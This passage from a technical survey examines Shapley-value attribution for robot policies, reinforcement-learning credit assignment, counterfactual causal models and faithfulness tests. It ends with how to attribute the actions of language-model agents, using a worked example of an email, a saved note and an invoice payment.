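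Kim and Park tested it on 30 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. For each task, they recorded one successful rollout and divided it into phases at points where the robot's movements changed abruptly. They shifted each boundary to the nearest moment when the policy takes new inputs. This gave three to six phases per task. Each player is one input during one phase, such as the wrist camera during the second phase, so a task has 12 to 24 players.

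To evaluate a coalition $S$, the software restarts the task from the same initial state. It gives the policy fresh observations for the players in $S$ and replaces the other inputs. In the main analysis, an average image replaces a camera's view, an average measurement replaces the robot's state, and an empty string replaces the instruction. The value $v(S)$ is the probability that the robot completes the task.

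Kim and Park sampled 128 random orders and added the players one at a time, which takes $128\times21=2{,}688$ rollouts for a task with 20 players. They found that the most important input changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In the tasks with varying goals, for example, the instruction mattered most at the start, and the wrist camera and the robot's state became more important later.

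Two standard tests compared this ranking of players with four others. Deletion replaces the one to five highest-ranked players and measures the loss of success, while insertion keeps only those players and measures how much success returns. Higher scores are better in both.

| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Separate Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
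| Replacing one player at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Static perturbation | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Static perturbation ranks inputs by how much replacing them changes the policy's immediate action, as in the first row of the plant's table. IMPACT-VLA clearly outperformed it on both tests. This was partly expected, because the tests measure success in re-run tasks, which is what IMPACT-VLA estimates. Still, the comparison shows that an input's effect on the immediate action is a poor guide to its effect on the outcome in these tasks.

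The advantage over Shapley values computed separately for each phase was not statistically clear. The per-phase version also re-runs the task, but it leaves the inputs in all other phases intact. With four inputs, it needs 16 coalitions per phase, or 80 for a five-phase task. This smaller calculation may be enough for someone who wants only a ranking. The low insertion scores suggest that the policy needs most of its inputs, since even the best five seldom restored success.

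### When later inputs compensate for earlier ones

Separate calculations for each phase cannot show how inputs in different phases depend on one another. Suppose a robot gets an early and a late look at a cup and needs only one of them to find it. The late look changes the outcome from failure to success only if the early look is unavailable. Each look gets a Shapley value of 1/2, which does not show that either can replace the other.

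Kim and Park therefore also measured interactions. For an early player $i$ and a later player $j$, they averaged the following quantity over coalitions $S$ containing neither:

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

A negative result means the later input helps more when the earlier one is missing. In the cup example, the result is $1-1-1+0=-1$.

Among 1,046 pairs with negative interactions, the later input raised the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points when the early input was available and by 8.2 points when it was not. The paper's finding that later inputs mattered 3.3 times more after early information was lost comes from these two numbers. The figure does not apply to inputs in general, because Kim and Park selected these pairs for having negative interactions, so the later input's contribution was bound to be larger when the early input was missing.

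Retesting some pairs on new coalitions gave better evidence. The average interaction was −0.066 for 38 strongly negative pairs and 0.006 for 60 control pairs, so some inputs do compensate for others. It was 0.182 for 52 strongly positive pairs, which means losing the early input made the later one less useful.

The robot could also succeed without returning to its original path. Among the negative pairs that qualified for this analysis, the later input helped rescue the task in 81.3% of cases, averaged over tasks. In 62.5% of cases, it did so without bringing the robot's hand back towards the recorded path. The rescue rate is high partly because of how the pairs were selected, but the results still show that measuring how far a robot strays from a reference path would miss many recoveries.

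### Replacement inputs are still artificial

In these experiments, the inputs that the software leaves alone are real observations of the robot's current situation, but the replacements are not. The robot's cameras never produce an average of many images, and an average state can contradict what the cameras show. Closed-loop attribution includes the effects of the policy's actions on the world, but it does not solve the problem of off-manifold inputs. A large attribution may mean that the policy relies on the information, or that the substitute disrupts its behavior.

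Kim and Park repeated the analysis with grey, blurred and noisy images. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.82, and the three highest-ranked players mostly stayed the same. But all these images are artificial. The paper also describes only one replacement each for the robot's state and the instruction, so some of the agreement may come from keeping those fixed.

Keeping the phases at their original times in every rerun creates another difficulty. If an unclear early image delays the robot, a phase that originally covered lifting an object may now cover reaching for it. The experiments also involved only one policy and one benchmark. They started only from successful runs, so they show what the policy needs to succeed, but not what causes it to fail when all its inputs are intact.

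### Actions as players

An investigator may want to know which decision, rather than which input, caused an outcome. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) treats each action in a rollout as a player. Its main aim is to help policies learn from delayed rewards, but the credits also explain what happened.

A game of skill and luck illustrates the problem. The first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin determines the reward, regardless of the last action. A sensible method should give the last action credit for a win on the skill branch but not on the luck branch.

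In terms of the characteristic function, $v(S)$ is the expected return when the actions in $S$ stay as they were and a baseline policy chooses the others. Li and colleagues define coalitions by the actions they replace, which gives the same Shapley values. Their simulation follows these rules:

- **Actions in the coalition.** If the rerun is in the same state as the original rollout at that step, it repeats the recorded action. If the state is different, the original policy chooses again.
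- **Replaced actions.** The baseline policy chooses.
- **Chance events.** If both state and action match the record, the rerun uses the recorded next state and reward. Otherwise, it draws new ones.

A version with only two actions is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the policy and the baseline both choose at random, and the agent has won on the skill branch. Keeping both actions gives a return of 1. Keeping only the first leaves the last to chance, so the expected return is 1/2. Keeping only the last gives 3/4, because half the reruns return to the skill branch and win, while the other half go to the luck branch and win half the time. Keeping neither gives 1/2. The Shapley values are therefore

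$$\phi_{\text{first}}=\tfrac12\bigl[\tfrac12-\tfrac12\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[1-\tfrac34\bigr]=\tfrac18,\qquad \phi_{\text{last}}=\tfrac12\bigl[\tfrac34-\tfrac12\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[1-\tfrac12\bigr]=\tfrac38$$

On the luck branch, both actions receive zero credit on average over the two coin results, which matches the pattern Li and colleagues want. The advantage, a common alternative, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. It also gives the last action on the luck branch zero credit, but it cannot distinguish between the two possible first actions, because both branches have an average reward of 1/2 under a random policy.

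### Credit compared with what?

The credits depend on the baseline policy. Li and colleagues show this in a small grid world, where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. When the baseline acts at random, all the steps receive similar credit, because the agent needs every one of them. If the baseline instead heads for the goal by the shortest path but ignores walls, the steps after the door receive almost no credit, since the baseline would have taken them anyway. Fetching the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline would not make share the credit equally.

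Both explanations are correct. The random baseline shows what distinguishes the agent from one with no skill, while the navigating baseline shows what the agent can do beyond finding a direct route. An engineer comparing a new controller with an old one would naturally use the old controller as the baseline.

During training, Li and colleagues use the policy itself as the baseline. Their algorithm, φ-PPO, replaces the environment's rewards with these credits. Their proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged fails for this baseline. The credits add up to the actual return minus the return of a rerun in which the same policy chooses every action again. This difference averages zero for every policy, so maximising the total credit cannot identify the best one.

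The evidence that the method helps learning therefore comes from the experiments. In a 100-step version of the skill-and-luck game, several older methods did at least as well as φ-PPO when the rewards had no added noise, but φ-PPO beat all ten competitors when the noise had a standard deviation of 3. In another 100-step game, where only the first action mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10, φ-PPO succeeded in every run, while the standard algorithms REINFORCE and PPO succeeded in about 58% and about 5% of runs, respectively.

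A third game required a sequence of correct actions while offering a smaller reward for stopping early. Only φ-PPO, combined with a memory that replays important rollouts, worked on sequences longer than ten steps. It needed fewer episodes than its competitors, but not fewer simulated steps once the 16 reruns per episode are counted. These games are all small and artificial, and the paper leaves tests on larger ones to future work.

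### Would the coin have landed the same way?

The rule for chance events implicitly assumes that changing an action can change the result of a coin toss that comes with it. Suppose the agent wins on the luck branch, and the toss comes with the last action. If a rerun changes that action, the rule requires a new toss, and the agent may lose. The last action then gets credit for the win even though it contributed nothing. A different causal model would keep the coin's original result whatever the agent did. The table gives the credits for the first and last actions under each model.

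| Result on the luck branch | New toss if the action changes | Same result whatever the action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 3/16, 3/16 | 1/4, 0 |
| Reward 0 | −3/16, −3/16 | −1/4, 0 |

Both models give the last action zero credit on average, so the problem does not appear in averages over many rollouts. However, the credit differs between the models for every individual win and loss. In the 100-step version, the toss comes at the second step, so Li and colleagues' published procedure would give this accidental credit to the second action.

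The paper's own appendix uses the other model in one example. A coin toss sets the return at 0 or 100, and one of two actions adds 1. The appendix gives this action a credit of exactly 1, which assumes the coin would have landed the same way after the other action. Under the paper's rule for chance events, comparing the two actions would give a credit of 51 after a lucky toss and −49 after an unlucky one.

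Li and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that it does not restrict which systems the method applies to, since any set of transition probabilities is compatible with a model in which chance events are independent for different states and actions. That may be enough for learning, which depends on averages, but it is not enough for explaining a single rollout, because other models are compatible with the same probabilities and give different explanations.

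*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible next states. Under the action taken, their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the system moves to state 2. Under another action, the probabilities would have been 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. That action would certainly have led to state 3 in one causal model and to state 4 in another. Both models reproduce all the probabilities exactly, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

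Under Li and colleagues' rule, a newly drawn state would be state 3 a quarter of the time. Oberst and Sontag consider a switch from state 2 to state 3 implausible, because the other action leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged and makes state 3 less likely. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability, under which one outcome changes to another only if the second has become more likely relative to the first. Many later papers adopt this condition, but it cannot be tested with data either.

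A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of possible answers. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) bounds each counterfactual probability over all compatible causal models. Without further assumptions, these bounds can be as wide as 0 and 1, which rules out no value. In one small example, two transitions have ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the bounds for both are 0 and 1. Adding stability and a related assumption narrows the bounds to exactly 0.4 and 0.6, without any new data.

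### Holding the noise fixed

Some methods recover the original chance events instead of drawing new ones. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (Sharma, Li and Jiao, 2022) does this to explain why a measurement changed between two times. The method assumes each variable equals a function of its causes plus noise, so subtracting the function's value from the observation gives the noise. It then replaces the inputs with their earlier values while keeping the noise fixed.

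In their example, a system crashes when its load reaches 0.9, and the load is $0.5X_1+0.4X_2+0.9X_3$. All three inputs change from 0 to 1 and the system crashes. The third input can cause the crash by itself, while the other two can do so only together. The Shapley formula gives 2/3 to the third input and 1/6 to each of the others.

With this method, the attributions need not add up to the whole observed change, because any part that comes from different noise at the two times is left unattributed. This is useful for estimating how much of an outcome was luck, although the estimate still depends on the assumption about how noise enters the system.

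In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) also infer the original noise and use it to trace how one decision affected an outcome. In their simulated case, a clinician follows an AI system's advice and a patient's treatment for sepsis fails. Overriding the advice at one step would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success, but it would also have changed what the clinician and the AI system did later.

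To separate these routes, Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate the chance of success if the clinician and the AI system had made the later decisions that follow from the override, but the override had not directly affected the patient. That chance is about 37%, so the later decisions account for 46% of the total effect. The researchers attribute the rest to changes in the patient's condition. They use Shapley values to divide the effect of the later decisions between the clinician and the AI system.

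Their calculation makes its own assumption about noise: under some fixed ordering of the results, a higher noise value never produces a lower result. Like Li and colleagues, they note that their assumption is compatible with every set of transition probabilities. The two groups can therefore start from the same transition probabilities and reach different conclusions about what would have happened in a particular case.

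### Finding the fault in a failed run

*Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding the component that caused a failure. The method uses a causal graph with one node for each variable at each time, so that feedback between components becomes a chain running forwards in time. It learns each component's normal behaviour from past data and recovers the noise in the failed run by subtraction. For each component and time, it replaces the noise with a normal value, restores the normal behaviour, and simulates the rest of the run. A repair that removes the failure gets a high score.

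Weilbach and colleagues call this score an approximate Shapley value, but they compute it by testing only one repair at a time. Suppose two faults occur together and either alone would cause the failure. Repairing one leaves the system broken, so neither repair appears to help, whereas Shapley values would divide the credit equally. They justify the shortcut by assuming that a failure has a single root cause, because simultaneous faults are rare. The assumption avoids a great deal of computation but excludes the cases for which Shapley values are most useful.

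The method was tested by adding disturbances to simulated systems. On a linear system, a neural network that repaired both the noise and the component's behaviour found the cause in 94% of 20 failed runs, compared with 59% when it repaired only the noise. For a nonlinear oscillator, the figures were 90% and 65%. The method depends heavily on the graph. Removing one of the linear system's four arrows reduced accuracy to 47%, while adding a false arrow reduced it only to 82%.

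Weilbach and colleagues also applied the method to high water on the River Ribble in England in March 2019. It attributed the excessive flow at one measuring station to a station upstream, which is plausible. But restoring normal behaviour at the upstream station did not bring the simulated flow below the threshold. They suspect that hidden common causes such as rain affected all the stations. The repair test is valuable here because a ranking alone would have identified the upstream station as a cause without showing that correcting it was not enough.

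### What re-running requires

The most accurate reruns need a simulator that can return to an earlier state, or at least to the same starting point. Resetting is easy in a computer game and often possible for a simulated robot. It is usually impossible for a patient, and a factory cannot restore its exact earlier temperature, wear and stock levels. Replacing inputs or actions in a real system can also be dangerous, since many coalitions are meant to make it fail.

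The other main drawback is the number of runs. Across Kim and Park's 30 tasks, the 128 random orders required 77,568 rollouts for each type of replacement. The estimates are still quite uncertain because each rollout either succeeds or fails, so adding one player changes the result by −1, 0 or 1. In test games with known answers, their average error was below 0.03. In a robot task with 20 players, however, the attributions add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.05. The largest attributions may be reliable while the order of the small ones is mostly noise.

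Longer rollouts make this harder because each additional action or phase adds players. Li and colleagues used as few as one rerun per episode during training, where errors can average out over thousands of episodes. To explain a single 13-step rollout in the grid world, they sampled 4,096 coalitions. Grouping actions into phases requires fewer reruns, but the explanation then can't identify a decisive action within a phase.

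If no simulator exists, analysts can learn a model from records, as Weilbach and colleagues did. Mistakes in the model then carry over into the attribution, especially when a change puts the system in a situation the records don't cover. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives the example of a sepsis model in which changing one dose prevents a bad outcome. Other models that fit the same limited data may predict the bad outcome even with the new dose.

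They calculate limits that cover uncertainty about both the transition probabilities and the causal model, assuming stability and the related condition from their earlier work. They then search for the smallest set of action changes that would have achieved a desired average return under every model within those limits. This identifies decisions worth changing but does not divide credit among them. For a hospital reviewing a death, a short list of changes that would have helped under every plausible model may be more useful than an exact division of credit under a single model.

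## How to test whether an attribution is faithful

An attribution is faithful if it is correct about a stated target. For a policy, the target can be its function (how it responds to any input it could receive), its behaviour on the inputs that occur, or the consequences of its actions.

The controller $g(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10(x_1-x_2)$ shows that an attribution can be right about one target and wrong about another. Its marginal values of 5.5 and −5 correctly describe the function but are misleading about its behaviour in the plant, where the output is always 0 or 1. The conditional values of 1/4 each correctly describe what can be inferred about the output from each reading in normal operation, but they don't show which readings the program uses.

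Neither set of values describes consequences, which also depend on how the system responds afterwards. Checking an attribution of consequences requires running the system again. In Kim and Park's robot tasks, an input's effect on the immediate action poorly predicted its effect on success.

Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, Sarpong and Commey's term for whether an expert finds an explanation convincing. They warn that an explanation can match an expert's annotations perfectly while the model relies on something else.

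### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces features in order of attribution, highest first, so the model's output should fall quickly if the attributions are right. An insertion test starts from a fully replaced input and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Neither test requires knowing the correct attributions in advance, but both need filler values for the replaced features, and an attribution method may use the same filler.

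A related score, faithfulness correlation, makes the effect of the filler easy to calculate. Evaluators hide various sets of features, add up the attributions in each set, and correlate these sums with the drops in output. The table shows this calculation for $g$ when both readings are 1.

| Hidden readings | Sum of marginal values | Sum of conditional values | Drop with marginal filler | Drop with conditional filler |
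|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.5 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Previous | −5 | 0.25 | −5 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the marginal filler, marginal values score a perfect 1 and conditional values score 0.03. With the conditional filler, the scores are reversed, so the choice of filler determines which method scores higher.

Menadjiev and colleagues call this problem "teaching-to-the-test". On synthetic data, their method, GRAIL, scored 0.87 with its own generator as the filler and −0.18 with a conventional one. Reporting both scores exposes the problem, but which score matters depends on whether the attribution is meant to explain the function itself or its behaviour on inputs that occur.

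Deletion and insertion can work well when the values that replace removed features still leave a realistic input. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested them on an image task with known correct attributions, and their scores agreed closely with the truth. Each pixel in that task was 0 or 1, so removing one presumably left another ordinary image, which is rarely the case when features are coupled.

### Retraining and randomising the model

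A large drop in a deletion test may mean that the removed feature matters, or only that the filler produced an input unlike the training data. ROAR ("RemOve and Retrain") is meant to distinguish these two explanations. Evaluators remove the highest-ranked features from the whole dataset, train a new model on what remains, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs.

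However, the retrained model can use inputs that the original ignored. Suppose engineers remove the current reading from the slow plant's data and train a new controller. It will learn to use the previous reading and work just as well. ROAR would then suggest that the current reading was unimportant, even if the original controller used nothing else. The test measures whether features carry information that the others lack, rather than whether a particular model uses them.

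Retraining is also slow. On a set of small images, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) filled the gaps with noisy linear estimates instead of a fixed value. Results with and without retraining then agreed more closely, so evaluators could skip retraining and finish in 33 seconds instead of over an hour. This shortcut is useful for anyone who wants ROAR's results, but those results still don't describe the original model.

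Another check replaces the model's weights with random numbers, or trains the model on shuffled labels. The attributions should then change, because an explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey regard these checks as necessary but not sufficient. Conditional values would usually pass, since random weights change the output on real inputs. Yet conditional values cannot distinguish $g$ from a controller that outputs the current reading. Sarpong and Commey's summary of published results has no entry for KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models.

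### Comparing attributions with a known process

With simulated data, researchers know how the features produce the outcome, but not how a trained model uses them. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows, 50 features and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. Both researchers work at the Bank of England, and its staff blog published the results in June 2026 as their own views.

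They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on each dataset, and applied SHAP, LIME and two other methods to each model. They then compared the top ten features with the ranking implied by the true weights, and repeated this 500 times. With independent features, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. With correlated features, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs the correlation was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

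SHAP describes the fitted model, while the true weights describe the process that generated the data. A mismatch between them therefore does not by itself support Cickovic and Serafino's conclusion that correlation makes these methods unreliable guides to what drives a model. A random forest may rely on a feature with zero true weight because it is correlated with a heavily weighted one. An attribution that reflects this reliance describes the forest correctly, even though it is wrong about the data. The same happened in the gene experiment in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, where marginal values were zero for genes the Lasso had dropped.

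The linear regression shows how the two kinds of error could be separated. With 50,000 rows, its fitted weights should be close to the true ones unless the noise is very large or some features nearly duplicate others. Marginal SHAP values in a linear model depend only on these weights and on how far each feature is from its average. If all the features vary equally, SHAP must therefore recover nearly the true ranking, however correlated the features are. A poor result for this model would suggest that the features have unequal scales or that a different variant of SHAP was used. For the other models, it would be a fairer test of the explanation to compare the attributions with how each fitted model's output changes when its inputs change.

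The simulations are still a good warning to anyone who uses SHAP to learn about the world, such as an economist looking for the causes of default. Cickovic and Serafino recommend explaining groups of related features and testing how the output responds to structured changes to the inputs.

### Comparing estimates with exact Shapley values

Comparing an estimate with the exact Shapley value tests whether the software computes that value accurately, but not whether the chosen definition of the value is appropriate. In *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane avoid one common mistake in such comparisons by comparing marginal methods with exact marginal values and conditional methods with exact conditional values.

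A method's measured error can depend on whether its estimates are compared with the exact marginal or the exact conditional attributions. On one dataset, filling gaps with zeros reproduced the marginal attributions with an error of 0.00, where error is 1 minus the correlation between the estimated and exact attributions. The same method had an error of 0.25 against the conditional attributions, although its calculations were correct.

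Papillon and colleagues built five synthetic datasets of moving points, some modelled on a human skeleton, and trained three types of neural network to classify the sequences. They compared ten attribution methods and three kinds of player: time windows, body joints, and single joints in single windows. The table shows some of the results for the skeleton data, with and without a repeating motion like walking.

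| Filler | Skeleton: windows | Skeleton: joints | Repeating motion: windows | Repeating motion: joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Conditional, learned by a network | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Conditional, drawn from the exact distribution | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

They conclude that the choice of players matters more than the choice of filler. Their main example is the repeating motion, where using joints instead of windows as players lowers the result from 0.87 to 0.22. In such data, every window contains much the same information, so dividing credit among windows explains little.

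The table supports the narrower conclusion that players and filler can't be chosen separately here, and that a learned filler needs its own check before anyone relies on it. On the repeating motion, the marginal filler did equally well with windows and joints, and the exact conditional distribution had an error of only 0.22 with windows. The very large error came from combining windows with a network that had learned the distribution badly.

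Even sampling from the exact distribution did not reduce the error to zero, because every method averaged only a few random draws. The benchmark also defines its targets slightly differently from usual. It replaces missing inputs with average values and runs the model once, while the usual definitions run the model on many draws and average the outputs. The two procedures can give very different answers for a controller that opens a valve above a certain pressure.

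Papillon and colleagues also tested real recordings of walking patients, heartbeats and everyday sounds, for which nobody knows the exact attributions. When the players were windows in the walking data, marginal sampling had the best faithfulness correlation for both models, at 0.96 and 0.95. On a deletion test, filling gaps with averages did better, scoring 0.29 and 0.35 compared with 0.12 and 0.16 for marginal sampling. On the sounds, marginal sampling did best on both tests. In all these comparisons, the evaluators removed players with the filler of the method being scored, so the scores reflect how disruptive each filler is as well as how good the attributions are.

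### Predicting what a policy will do

If an explanation describes a policy correctly, someone who reads it should be able to predict the policy's decisions in new situations. Kim, Mun and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026). For the benchmark, they trained three policies to play Crafter, a game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. One policy seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters.

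The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question, such as why the policy made a pickaxe instead of a sword. A language model reads the explanation and derives five predictions from it. Each prediction names a change to the game state and the action the policy should then take. The software, not the language model, makes the change, runs the policy and checks whether the policy takes the predicted action.

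| Explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Raw output of SHAP and two other tools | 0.20 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 |
| Language model with tools, no verification | 0.17 |
| Same, with the draft revised after general reflection | 0.18 |
| Same, with individual claims verified | 0.46 |

In the last version, the language model splits its draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the policy. To test a claim that the policy made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, the language model can remove the iron from the state and see whether the action changes. Verification raised the score by 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28) when Kim and colleagues scored identical drafts side by side, whereas reflection without tests made almost no difference.

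These results do not measure SHAP alone, because the raw output also included counterfactual examples and highlights of the game. The task was also outside what SHAP is defined to do. A Shapley value divides up the output for the current state, and a reader generally cannot work out from it which action the policy would take after a particular change. Some of the low score is therefore due to missing rather than false information. Even so, fluent text based on the tools' output misled readers about the policy as often as text written without that output.

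Verification also has an advantage similar to sharing a filler, because both verification and the benchmark that grades the explanations work by editing the state and running the policy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give an unverified explainer the same number of extra runs. They also acknowledge that the tests differ between explanations, so they may be easier for an explanation with a few simple claims. The tests cover only the policy's next action, not the rest of the game, and some of the edited states may never arise in play.

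Familiar data can make this kind of test too easy. On three standard datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model scored 0.74 without using the classifier, higher than the 0.70 for verified explanations, because it could use general knowledge to predict what a classifier would do. When Kim and colleagues retrained each classifier without its most important feature, these predictions became less accurate, while verified explanations scored about the same as before, at 0.71.

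### What a Shapley value cannot reveal

Some questions can't be answered even with an exact Shapley value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete (meaning they satisfy the efficiency axiom) and linear. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference input.

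The theorem, published in *PNAS* in 2024, has two further conditions. The question must concern the model's behaviour close to the input being explained, for example whether a slightly higher reading would raise the output. The model must also come from a class rich enough that its behaviour near this input places few constraints on its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

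A model with one input shows why the result holds. Suppose a pressure reading is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the model outputs the reading itself. At a reading of 0.8, the input's attribution is the output minus the average output, or $0.8-0.5=0.3$. Now change the model so that it outputs $1.6-x$ for readings between 0.7 and 0.9. The output at 0.8 is still 0.8 and the average is still 0.5, so the attribution is still 0.3. But a small rise in pressure from 0.8 now lowers the output instead of raising it.

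With one input, completeness alone fixes the attribution, and linearity carries the argument over to models that add up functions of several inputs. Any rule for deciding between two such local behaviours from the attribution must therefore satisfy

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le1$$

where each term is the rule's success rate on the least favourable model of its kind. Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1.

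The theorem limits what a reader can infer from Shapley values about nearby inputs. It does not prevent Shapley values, which are complete and linear, from correctly dividing the gap between a prediction and the average. The theorem is easy to overstate. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can combine completeness, linearity and a form of faithfulness, and that disagreement among methods is therefore unavoidable.

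The guarantee may fail only in the worst case, and trained models may be smoother than the reversed one above, but someone has to show that the installed model is smooth. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make this requirement precise. They start with all the models that could have given the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also have given the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the starting set, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels.

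By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unrestricted depth but informative for shallow ones. An uninformative explanation may still rule out some models, so some of these attributions may still be useful. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could publish guarantees about a model's simplicity or robustness, or explain a region around an input instead of a single point.

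A more direct way to find the slope is to run the model at 0.79 and 0.81. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because repeated runs designed for that task can then outperform elaborate attribution methods. The verified explanations in Crafter get their advantage from the same approach.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models use correlated features differently. A complete ranking always puts one feature ahead of the other. In the slow plant, a faithful ranking puts the current reading first for one controller and the previous reading first for another. A stable ranking must be the same for both controllers, so it cannot be faithful to both. An engineer with one installed controller would naturally give up stability across controllers. A scientist who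 trains many models to study the same data may prefer to leave the two features tied.

### What to report

Since no test covers all three targets, readers need to know what an attribution was meant to describe and how its makers checked it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, which the table applies to the marginal values of $g$.

| Item | Entry for the controller |
|---|---|
| Model and output | $g$, and its numerical output when both readings are 1 |
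| Features and display | Each reading is a player; values keep their signs |
| Background distribution | Operating record: (0,0) and (1,1), equally often |
| Characteristic function | Marginal |
| Choice of coalitions | All four |
| Axioms | All four Shapley axioms; an unused input gets zero |
| Approximation and random seeds | None; the calculation is exact |
| Sanity check | With random weights $a$ and $b$, the values become $a/2$ and $b/2$, as they should |
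| Faithfulness and stability | Correlation of 1 with the marginal filler and 0.03 with the conditional one; changing the current reading by $d$ changes its value by $11d$ |
| Known failure modes | Two of the four coalitions use inputs that never occur |

Without the last two rows, an engineer would read the values of 5.5 and −5 as describing the plant's normal operation.

The checklist is for explanations of single predictions, so coupled systems need additional items. A report that uses causal or asymmetric Shapley values should give the causal graph or ordering they assume and the reasons for choosing it. If the explanation is of a policy, the report should name the policy that generated the background data, because a different one would produce different correlations. It should also state whether later inputs and actions could respond to each change, and which outcome the evaluators measured.

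Complete reporting also helps settle apparent disagreements between methods. Sarpong and Commey advise checking that two methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their characteristic functions and backgrounds, and then measuring the approximation error in each. A difference between the results counts as a substantive disagreement only if all of these match.

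## Attributing the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending a message. Before each action, the model's input consists of its instructions, the results of earlier tool calls, notes from its memory, and its earlier reasoning. Unlike the inputs to a factory controller, which fit on one line of a report, this text grows with every step.

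Most of the text a language-model agent reads results from its own earlier actions. A search result appears only because the agent searched, and its memory contains only what it chose to save. The original instructions and new user messages come from outside, although the messages may be replies to something the agent wrote. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how one error can spread from step to step. A mistake in reading the surroundings limits the agent's reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool after four steps, and causes a visible failure after seven.

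### An email, a note and a payment

Suppose an agent reads an email about an invoice, saves a note about it, and later pays the invoice. The probability of payment is 0.9 if the model's input includes the email, the note or both, and 0.1 if it includes neither.

Deleting only the email from that text leaves the payment as likely as before, because the note is still there. Deleting only the note doesn't change the probability either. Shapley values credit both the email and the note. Whichever is added first raises the probability of payment from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each 0.4.

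The investigator could also restart the agent from a point before the email arrives and withhold the email. The agent then has nothing to write a note about, and the probability of payment falls to 0.1. If the investigator delivers the email but stops the agent from saving a note, the probability stays at 0.9.

| Calculation | Email | Note | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one text just before the payment | 0 | 0 | Would the agent be less likely to pay if only this text were missing? |
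| Shapley values of the two texts | 0.4 | 0.4 | How much of the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 does each text get if both count equally? |
| Run the agent again without the email, or without saving a note | 0.8 | 0 | How much less likely would the payment be if this event had not happened? |

The deletion result matters to someone who wants to block the payment by editing the agent's text, because it shows that removing one text is not enough. The 0.8 is the relevant figure for identifying what triggered the payment. Asymmetric Shapley values, with the email first, also give 0.8 and 0.

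The equal split depends on a coalition that contains the note but not the email. This history is off-manifold because the agent could not have summarised an email it never received. If including the note in a coalition means only that the agent is allowed to write one, the email gets 0.8 and the note gets 0, even when the calculation averages over both orders.

Many agents drop old text to save space. Suppose the agent has dropped the email by the time of the payment, so the model's input includes the note but not the email. Re-running without the email now lowers the probability by 0.8, and so does re-running without the note. Neither event is enough alone, so the Shapley values for the re-runs are 0.4 each. These values are the same as when the two texts were interchangeable, although both events are now necessary. The interaction measure from the robot experiments distinguishes the two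 cases, since it is −0.8 for the interchangeable texts and +0.8 for the necessary events.

### Coalitions that fail and coalitions without a meaning

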